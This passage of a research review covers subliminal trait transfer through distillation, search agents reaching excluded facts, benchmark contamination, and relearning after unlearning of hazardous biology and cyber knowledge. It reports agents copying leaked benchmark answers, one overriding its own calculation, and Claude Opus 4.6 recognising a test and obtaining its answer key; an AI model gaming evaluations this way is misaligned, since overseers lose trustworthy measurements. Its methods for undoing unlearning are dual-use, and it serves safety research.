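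Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) take a more sceptical view in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead. It was also fragile to other changes, such as removing the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without one. The rate before training was 8.9 percent.

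Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect without LoRA, by training all 160 million weights of Pythia, a small open model. They also tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be, by counting the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those |
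|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared ancestry therefore helps subliminal learning a great deal but isn't necessary for it, at least in small models. This slightly weakens one of Google DeepMind's arguments about Gemini's date confusion. Its researchers took the different starting weights of teacher and student as evidence that subliminal learning was not the cause.

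Soft labels transferred preferences more consistently than text and with less training. The teacher model in Tang and colleagues' study put words related to its favourite animal among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did, even though the text never mentioned the animal. When the researchers removed 43 tokens for animal names from the training signal, most of the transfer disappeared. As with Behrens and Zdeborová's missing class, the student learned about something absent from the text because the teacher's probabilities still included it.

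### Traits, skills and facts

Nearly all of this research concerns preferences and behaviours. The relevant risk for exclusion is that a student model could learn a specific fact, such as a name or a date, from text unrelated to that fact. No published experiment seems to have shown this.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result. The researchers created a small neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. Its weights were random, so no language model could have read about it. A teacher model learned to imitate the network from 50,000 examples, then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The researchers deleted everything that contained digits or task-related words, trained a student model on the rest, and measured how much of the variation in the network's outputs each model could predict.

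| Model | Variation in the outputs explained |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92% |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 38% |
| Best simple linear formula | 27% |
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 0% |

The student that had only the text learned the form of the answers but nothing about their content. It always answered with four whole numbers, which the original model did in 0.1 percent of cases.

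Text alone worked better for a skill the student already had in part. Training on another teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher the arbitrary rule of answering in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences followed the rule 23.5 percent of the time, and never answered in French when the name was a man's. With a different kind of teacher, a student learned the rule from text alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences.

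An arbitrary rule is similar to an arbitrary fact, so models may also pick up facts from unrelated text. The results also suggest that such text strengthens what is already in a model more easily than it adds something new. If the same holds for facts, this channel is more likely to restore knowledge a model has unlearned than to teach a model something it never read.

One reason to expect facts to be harder to pass on than preferences is that the channel is imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers 30 possible favourites in categories such as colours, animals and cities. In 75 percent of cases, another answer gained more in the student than the teacher's own favourite did. For instance, a teacher whose favourite was emerald increased the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A student can still acquire a preference that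 is roughly right, but a fact such as a password is useless unless it is exact.

A single fact probably leaves a much weaker mark on unrelated text than an instruction to love cats, which is active the whole time a teacher is writing. The instruction's mark is strong enough that Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, could often reconstruct the instruction from the teacher's numbers. They searched for the system prompt that best predicted the data, and in 18 of 20 runs the prompt they found named the right animal. The method sometimes worked even on data from which students had failed to learn the preference, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the data are clean.

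A founding year stored among a model's billions of weights is unlikely to affect a list of numbers the model generates. Suppose it did, and each token multiplied the odds in favour of the right year by 1.000001 on average. Even a perfect reader would need about 700,000 tokens to double those odds. Companies distil on far more text than that, but real training would extract the information much less efficiently, and other differences between the models would obscure most of the signal.

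Defences against subliminal learning depend on knowing what to look for. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how far a student moved towards a particular trait during training and penalized movement outside a narrow band. This cut the rate of malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 percent with little loss of performance on the main task. Nobody could set up such a measurement for every fact in a teacher's training data.

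The more pressing danger for excluded knowledge is a teacher that states the fact in ordinary words or gives it a high probability. The surest protection is a teacher that also lacks the knowledge, such as the 1913 model that Luo and colleagues used. A teacher that has unlearned the subject can offer similar protection. Most developers would lose a lot by choosing such a teacher, because the best teachers are large general models whose training data they can't inspect.

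## Looking it up: search and other tools

Even if neither a model's training data nor its teachers contained an excluded fact, the model may be able to find it on the web. Many AI products now let a model search while it works on a request. The results go into the prompt, so the model can use them without any change to its weights.

### From a web page to the prompt

A search agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its searches. The model writes a query, and the software returns a list of web addresses with short extracts. The model picks a page, the software adds the page's text or a summary to the prompt, and the model searches again or answers. Databases, uploaded files and other AI models can supply text in the same way.

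Deeb and Roger's definition of removal doesn't cover this, because it concerns only the weights. Let Y again be the year in which the WHO was founded, θ the weights, and d a document that a search adds to the prompt. The weights and the document together contain this much information about Y:

I(Y; θ, d) = I(Y; θ) + I(Y; d | θ).

Perfect filtering makes I(Y; θ) zero. The other term, I(Y; d | θ), is the information about Y that the document adds to what the weights already contain. If the document gives the year, the two terms add up to H(Y), the full uncertainty about the year, no matter how thoroughly the training data was filtered.

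*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that for this reason unlearning alone can't control what people do with a model. Its example is a developer who wants a model that can't reason about tigers. Even if the developer removes the concept perfectly, the model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", and it needs the last two to recognize a zebra. A user can restore the missing concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The same is true of a model that never read about tigers, so a better unlearning method would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They exclude privacy from the argument because the goal there is to withdraw someone's data from training.

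The paper makes an argument and reports no measurements. In its example, the user must already know what a tiger is, which limits the harm the model can do. Search removes that limit, because the description can come from a page the user has never seen. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that filters have weaknesses too. Whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a refusal may reveal to a malicious user which recipes are dangerous.

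### The open-book experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from the abstract of each of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered them "closed-book", with no help, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did a model trained on unfiltered data.

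Circuit-breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, did block this. It adds small trainable parts to several of the network's layers and trains them to preserve the model's internal activity on harmless examples but push it towards a right angle to its original direction on harmful ones. Filtered models that also had this training resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. The two methods complement each other because filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights and circuit-breaking interferes with the use of knowledge in the prompt. However, a legitimate researcher who gives such a model a paper on the subject will probably get poor help with it.

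No defence held when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstracts. One likely reason is that circuit-breaking is fragile. In another of their tests, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it and connect it to a search tool.

The open-book questions were designed to be easy. Each answer was in a single abstract, which the researchers gave the model. The experiment shows that a filtered model can read a hazardous passage, but not that it can find the passage, choose between conflicting papers or combine dozens of them.

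O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a fact stated in one abstract, but less so if the answer is scattered across many technical papers that an amateur can't follow.

### Agents that find the answers to a test

Most measurements of this channel come from benchmarks, because their questions and answers are often on the web. An agent that finds them can copy an answer instead of working it out. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in three agents from the search company Perplexity. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from HuggingFace, a website where researchers share models and datasets.

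This happened for about 3.4 percent of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. The rate was about 1 percent for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2 to 4 percent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, compared it with the one on HuggingFace and submitted the one on HuggingFace.

Agents often did better on contaminated questions than on others, but the contaminated questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked HuggingFace and asked the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15 percent. Only about 3 percent of all questions were affected, so this would change an overall score by half a percentage point at most.

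The check covered only HuggingFace addresses containing the benchmark's name, so it probably missed many leaks. When the researchers restricted the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had helped. However, some of those pages may have been legitimate sources, and the date filter was unreliable for pages without a recorded date. The results also don't apply to every agent, since those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a HuggingFace page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

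In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the content of the pages as well as their addresses. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks, and a judge model decided whether the text the agent retrieved gave away the answer. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share for which the agent retrieved the answer |
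|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams, and its questions have spread to revision websites and forums. When the agent retrieved an answer to one of these questions, its accuracy rose from 19 percent at that step to 79 percent at the next. The jump is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted a step with no answer yet as wrong. Search results from sites that host benchmarks did not consistently help on their own, so counting them is a poor way to measure how much an agent has copied.

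Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. Copied answers can explain at most 2 percentage points of that, because the agent retrieved the answers to only 3 of the 149 questions. The 4 percent appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8 percent) and its score on those for which no suspicious address turned up (20.8 percent). Those questions may just have been harder. On MedQA, the agent scored higher on the questions with no suspicious address than on the full set.

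Frequent leaks also don't necessarily raise a model's score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without, so it could already answer nearly all of them. A model that lacked the answers could have gained much more from the same pages.

### Anthropic's review of BrowseComp

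BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its method of detecting cheating and rechecked the results of Claude Opus 4.6. An update to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 11 of the model's solutions were not legitimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two of these cases the model recognized the test and obtained the answer key. In the other nine, the model apparently came across leaked benchmark material during its search.

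Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points. The same review of Claude Sonnet 4.6 also found 11 such solutions, but that model solved only five of the problems again, according to Anthropic's system card. The numbers are small, but they suggest that leaks help a model more when it is less able to find the answer properly.

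In these results, one copy of the model delegated searches to others. When a single copy of Opus 4.6 worked alone, the review found only three improper solutions. A team of agents probably searches more, so it comes across more leaks.

Anthropic also described how agents can create a new kind of leak by searching. Some online shops turn each search on their site into a permanent page, with the query in its address. Suppose an agent trying to identify an obscure novelist searches a shop for its best guess and a few clues, and a search engine lists the resulting page. A later agent with the same question is likely to search for similar words, so it may find the page and read the earlier agent's guess. One of Anthropic's agents correctly concluded that such pages were left by other agents working on the same question.

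A page of this kind may contain only a wrong guess, and no published study seems to have measured how often such pages change a model's answer. But each new test can add more of these pages. An agent that has some excluded knowledge could also pass it to an agent that lacks it, without either developer meaning to publish anything.

### Remedies and where they fail

**Blocked sites.** The simplest remedy is to stop an agent from opening certain pages. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked any web address that contained one of 27 patterns. Some patterns covered whole websites, such as HuggingFace and the homework site Course Hero, while others covered a single X post or Hacker News discussion. Another model then read the transcripts for signs of cheating, and people checked the cases it flagged. A better version of this review later found three more cases.

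Blocking a list of addresses misses copies at any other address, and the pages that shops create are on sites with no obvious connection to any benchmark. Canary strings don't solve this either. Han and colleagues found that people had removed them from some of the copies uploaded to HuggingFace. Blocking a dangerous subject is harder still, because the relevant facts may be spread over thousands of scientific papers, and an agent that can't open scientific journals is much less useful.

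**Fixed collections.** An evaluator can instead cut the agent off from the live web. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 the questions with their answers and had it search for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents were sufficient. The researchers also added many distracting documents to keep the right ones hard to find. Because the collection is fixed, pages that leak answers can't be added later, and every agent searches the same material.

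Researchers can also use the collection to compare search tools. GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions with a simple tool that matches words and 70.1 percent with one that compares meaning. A model's access to excluded knowledge therefore depends partly on its search tool, which neither filtering nor unlearning changes.

Limiting an agent's search to a fixed collection keeps out leaked answers only if the collection doesn't contain them. Wang and colleagues tested an agent from the company Valyu that seems to search selected sources, such as the medical database PubMed, rather than the whole web. It opened pages with leaked answers for none of 100 MedQA questions, but for 78 percent of questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark written from papers in PubMed.

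Fixing the documents also doesn't remove what is already in the model's weights. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six models could answer between 20 and 44 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without search, counting a question as answered if at least one of four attempts was correct. After every document that supported an answer was removed from the collection, the models' average with search was 6.2 percent, compared with 26.1 percent without it. The remaining documents probably led them away from answers they could have recalled. An evaluator who tests a model only with a cleaned search tool could therefore conclude that it lacks knowledge that is still in its weights.

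**Recent facts.** *LiveNewsBench* (2026) points out that with older questions, it is unclear whether a model found the answer or remembered it. *LiveBrowseComp* avoids this problem with 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the previous 90 days. The facts come from sources such as film databases, sports results and earthquake records. The researchers left out major world events because models may learn about those quickly. Without search, every model scored below 2 percent.

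| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven models with search | 51.4–77.3% | 28.0–43.2% |
| People with search | 30% | 31% |

People found the two sets about equally hard, but the models did 14 to 36 points worse on the recent facts. One reason may be that models use what they remember to decide what to search for. On BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of the models' queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. If so, filtering should still offer some protection when a model can search, because a model with little background in a subject has less idea where to look. The open-book experiment could not have shown this effect, since it gave the models the right page.

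The comparison also partly supports O'Brien and colleagues' point about users who can search for themselves. On facts the models could not remember, the best model did only moderately better than people with a web search. However, those people had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, so an agent could save an ordinary user a lot of time.

Later models will learn today's recent facts in training. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) therefore generates its 800 questions automatically from the live web, so that its developers can easily replace any that become too widely known. New questions can still leak during a search. The LiveBrowseComp dataset, for example, is on HuggingFace, where an agent might find it. New questions also only make a test fairer, and don't help a developer keep a dangerous fact from users.

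**Trusted users.** O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could filter its training data and keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database. The model could search the database only when working for a user the developer trusts, such as a vaccine researcher. The developer could then withdraw one person's access at any time, which is impossible when the knowledge is in weights that all users share.

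The researchers did not test this proposal. It would fail if the same material were on the open web and the model could search there, or if someone stole a trusted user's account. It also can't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can connect it to their own database.

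## Relearning after unlearning

After unlearning, a model's weights often still contain knowledge that the model no longer shows, and further training can bring it back. Researchers call this relearning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attempt it, and so can customers of some companies that offer fine-tuning on the models they host. It can also happen by accident, when a business fine-tunes an unlearned model for a purpose unrelated to the excluded subject.

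### What two unlearning methods change

Gradient difference, which trains backwards on the forget set and normally on the retain set, minimizes

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + α L_retain(θ),

where L_forget and L_retain measure how badly the model predicts each set, and α sets how much the retain set counts. If α is zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. The loss on an answer to which the model gives probability p is −ln p. At 90 percent this is 0.1, at 1 percent it is 4.6, and it has no upper limit. Training can therefore always lower the total by making the model worse on the forget set, and it can ruin the whole model if α is too small.

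This formula concerns only the model's outputs. It doesn't specify which weights should change, so training may block an answer late in the network and leave the stored association intact.

RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, works at one chosen layer. Let h_θ(x) be the activity there when the model reads text x, and h₀(x) the original model's activity on the same text. RMU minimizes

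L(θ) = E_forget ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here E is an average over the texts in a set, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the activity along it. The first term moves the activity on every forget text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive noise. The second keeps the activity on retain texts as it was. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed the usual practice for this family of methods and updated only some of the weights in three layers, so whatever the other layers stored about the subject did not change.

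The two approaches fail in different ways. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) compares RMU with LLMU, a close relative of gradient difference. On WMDP's biology questions, Llama 3 8B fell from 71.0 percent to 3.0 percent with LLMU and to 10.8 percent with RMU. Both scores are far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because the models often gave no usable answer. When the LLMU model did answer, it was right 59.4 percent of the time, which implies that it answered only about 5 percent of the questions. Those may have been easy ones, but the low score clearly came more from failing to answer than from lacking the knowledge. Translating the questions into Hindi raised the score to 37.4 percent. When the RMU model answered, it was right 29.6 percent of the time, so it was mostly guessing. It may still have held the knowledge, because noise in the middle of a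 network can hide what the rest of it stores.

### Why hidden knowledge can return quickly

Suppose a model stores a subject's facts in many places, and unlearning adds one change that blocks them all. Training that removes the block for some of the facts will also remove it for the rest. Teaching a model the answers to 157 independent four-option questions takes 314 bits of information, two for each question. Removing a shared block can take much less information, and the training examples don't have to contain any of the answers.

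Deeb and Roger deliberately built a case in which the stored facts had to survive unlearning. They taught a model the random birthdays of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98 percent accurate. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set to stop the model from blocking all birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays and 82 percent on the others. Retraining on part of the unlearned set quickly brought accuracy back to 83 percent.

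Dang and colleagues found something similar in a model they had not designed to hide facts. After unlearning with a variant of RMU, Zephyr 7B scored 26.8 percent on WMDP's biology questions, down from 63.9 percent. When they cancelled the average shift that unlearning had caused in the model's activity, the score returned to 62.8 percent without retraining. They needed the original model to measure the shift, so the method would be of little use to an attacker, but the recovery shows that nearly all the knowledge was still there.

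### Retraining on known facts

If a model recovers unlearned knowledge after further training on text that contains the answers, it may be learning them again, so the recovery does little to prove that the knowledge was still there. Earlier studies measured how much training it took to restore the knowledge, but they had no reliable way to tell how little training would show that the model had kept it all along.

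To avoid reteaching the facts they tested, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some unlearned facts and tested it on others. They took 785 facts that shared as little information as possible and divided them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. The fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't reveal when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If the model can give the second date after retraining on the first, the second date must already have been in its weights.

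The experiments used dates of 20th-century events, a thinned-out version of WMDP, MMLU questions, and random birthdays, which the model first had to learn. Related MMLU subjects were kept together so that the retraining and test questions came from different fields. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, unlearning was allowed to reduce accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 percent.

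The measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining).

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6 percent before unlearning, 28.7 percent after unlearning with RMU, and 54.6 percent after retraining on other questions. The recovery rate is about 54.6 / 57.6, or 95 percent. This is approximate because the original model scored 57.6 percent without the retraining. If retraining had raised that score to 60 percent, the rate would be 91 percent.

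The recovery rate also has to account for guessing. A model that had lost everything would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, for a recovery rate of 25 / 57.6, or 43 percent. If we count only the part of each score above guessing, the model recovered (54.6 − 25) / (57.6 − 25), or 91 percent, of what it had before.

For facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88 percent with all three methods. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25 percent, retraining brought back most of the historical dates. The need to preserve other abilities therefore can't be the main reason that unlearning fails.

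The figures could be off by about 5 percentage points because they come from two runs with 157 questions each. The researchers also chose the retraining settings that worked best on the test facts, which makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is. Neither problem is large enough to change the conclusion. A more important limit is that, although a high rate shows that the facts were still in the weights, a low rate doesn't show that they had gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network.

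### Students that matched an oracle

Deeb and Roger's methods were crude, but Lee and colleagues found that even the best result training on outputs could achieve, a near-perfect match with an oracle, did not stop their bilingual model from relearning Korean quickly. They also took a model trained on all four arithmetic operations and matched it to an oracle trained only on addition and subtraction. The matched model still learned multiplication and division much faster than the oracle did.

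A fresh student, trained from random starting weights to match the same oracle, learned Korean or multiplication about as slowly as the oracle did. The two students had the same teacher and almost the same outputs, so the difference in learning speed must come from their starting weights. Many settings of the weights give the same outputs, and training tends to find one close to where it began. If a model could already read Korean, the closest setting still contains most of what it needs for Korean.

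A developer who has an oracle doesn't need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model. They produced this model with gradient difference, RMU, or MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all next tokens when it reads forget texts. They then trained a fresh student on the unlearned model's probabilities. The student kept most of the wanted abilities and resisted relearning much better than its teacher, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

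This is consistent with the experiments in which soft labels carried memorized data from teacher to student, because here unlearning had already changed the teacher's probabilities. An unlearned teacher that spreads its predictions evenly over Korean text teaches the student almost nothing about Korean, even if its weights still contain the language. The protection depends on how thorough the unlearning was. In arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU still got 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems right, compared with 1.3 percent for MaxEnt, and its student resisted relearning less well.

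### UNDO

Training a fresh student means paying for most of pretraining again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it and then uses distillation to repair the damage. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN.

Here θ_suppressed are the weights after unlearning, and N is random noise of the kind developers use to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α (not the α of the unlearning formulas) runs from 0 to 1, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains noise at 6 percent of the usual strength. With both set to 1, the student starts as a new, randomly initialized network.

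The damaged model then learns from the undamaged unlearned one until it has regained at least 95 percent of the desired performance or gone through the pretraining data once. More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes longer to repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while multiplication needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α. Lee and colleagues report that, at its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing power.

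UNDO still takes an enormous amount of compute for a large model. It also saves labelling, since it needs labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering has to classify all of it. But automatic classifiers can now scan a whole corpus with little compute, so this advantage is smaller than it looks. UNDO makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one and can unlearn the subject first.

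These results also come from models with only 100 million weights. On WMDP, UNDO made the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015 percent of Gemma's original training data. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a full repair would do better on a model of this size.

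### Which parts of the model change

Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why some changes are so easy to reverse. They used principal component analysis to rank the directions in which a model's internal activity varies, from the most variation to the least. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation across the forget set, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

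The dominant components are common to most texts on a subject, so almost any example pushes the model along them. Minor components differ more from one text to the next. For a simplified network, Xiao and colleagues derive that the share of the change along component k that retraining reverses is about

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is the variation along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has gone on long enough to reverse 95 percent of the change along one component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variation, it will have reversed only 3 percent.

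If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant ones before calculating the unlearning objective. They added this step to RMU, to MLP Breaking, which disrupts the parts of each layer that are thought to store facts, and to CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from each weight update. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, which measures general knowledge.

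| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU on minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking on minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, on minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

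The new step made little difference on its own. CIR accounted for most of the effect, but it also avoids the dominant components, so its success fits the explanation. A more direct check was to remove the same number of middle-ranking or random components instead. Accuracy after retraining was then 36.9 or 37.6 percent, about the same as with CIR alone, so it does seem to matter which components the method avoids.

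Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, studied weights instead of activity. They argue that how well an unlearned model resists relearning depends on whether the changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set and not for the retain set. Earlier research had suggested that resistance increases as the weights move further from the original, but random damage also moves weights a long way.

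They score each weight w by the strength of its input on the two kinds of text:

forget importance = |w| × (input on forget texts) / (input on retain texts).

A weight's forget importance is the weight times its average input on forget texts, divided by its average input on retain texts. Retain importance swaps the two averages. A weight of 0.5 whose input averages 4 on forget texts and 1 on retain texts has a forget importance of 2 and a retain importance of 0.125. The forget-retain alignment gap is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes from unlearning and the forget importances, minus the cosine similarity between those squared changes and the retain importances. A high gap means that unlearning mostly changed weights that receive little input on retain texts. Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its input, so later training on retain texts will barely change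 those weights.

Across 30 unlearned models, the gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that came back, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The distance the weights had moved had a correlation of −0.36. Without the models from Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for the distance. Calculating the gap takes little compute because it needs no retraining. However, methods that change all the weights a little get scores close to zero, so the gap is much better at separating these methods from selective ones than at ranking them against each other.

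Their own method sets the weights with the highest forget importance to zero. They tested it mainly on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model the biographies of invented authors and then make it unlearn some of those biographies. In the next table, a higher score means that more of the forgotten answers can be extracted.

| Model | Before further training | After training on retained authors | After training on forgotten authors | After training on both |
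|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, never taught the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, selective pruning by Chen and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, never taught the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, selective pruning by Chen and colleagues | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 |

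The pruned models came close to those never trained on the forgotten authors, but they lost much of their general usefulness. The smaller one scored 0.384 for general usefulness, compared with 0.596 for the model trained without those authors. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, pruning cut the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, which is still well above guessing. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points.

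### Does any method hold?

Unlearning methods that score well before retraining can still score badly after it. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes a method that repairs retained knowledge before each forgetting step and stops unlearning a token once the model's predictions for it are uncertain enough. On TOFU, the method scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, where 1 is best. After one pass of training on the forget set, its score fell by an average of 69 percent to roughly 0.25, about what the least effective method in the study scored without retraining. A rival method, PDU, lost 61 percent. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran this test only once for each setting.

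Retraining has also overcome defences designed specifically against fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested two, including RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal activity on harmful text, and both weakened considerably as retraining went on. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise and recovered as much knowledge as they could get by fine-tuning the original model.

With enough training on text that contains the forgotten facts, a model will relearn them whichever unlearning method was used. This is weak evidence about unlearning, because a model that never had the facts would eventually learn them too. It is more useful to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the facts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same short training raised RMU models above 0.74 but left models that had never been trained on those authors below 0.09, so the RMU models must have been recovering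 facts they still had.

The claim goes further than the evidence if the training text contains only other facts. After a limited amount of retraining, Xiao and colleagues' best combination still scored within about 7 points of guessing on cybersecurity questions and within 2 on biology. Their own formula implies that more retraining would reverse more of the change, but they also argue that updates along the minor components partly cancel out, in which case some of the change would last. No published study seems to have tested the newest methods for long enough to settle this.

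### Does unrelated text restore knowledge?

Doshi and Stickland found that training an unlearned model on harmless text can bring back the excluded subject. They trained their unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, and tested them again on WMDP's biology questions. The finding matters to businesses that fine-tune unlearned models on their own documents.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web pages |
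|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Dang and colleagues got the opposite result with Zephyr and their variants of RMU. A small number of texts from the forget set, or from a related field, fully restored the knowledge, but Wikipedia articles did not.

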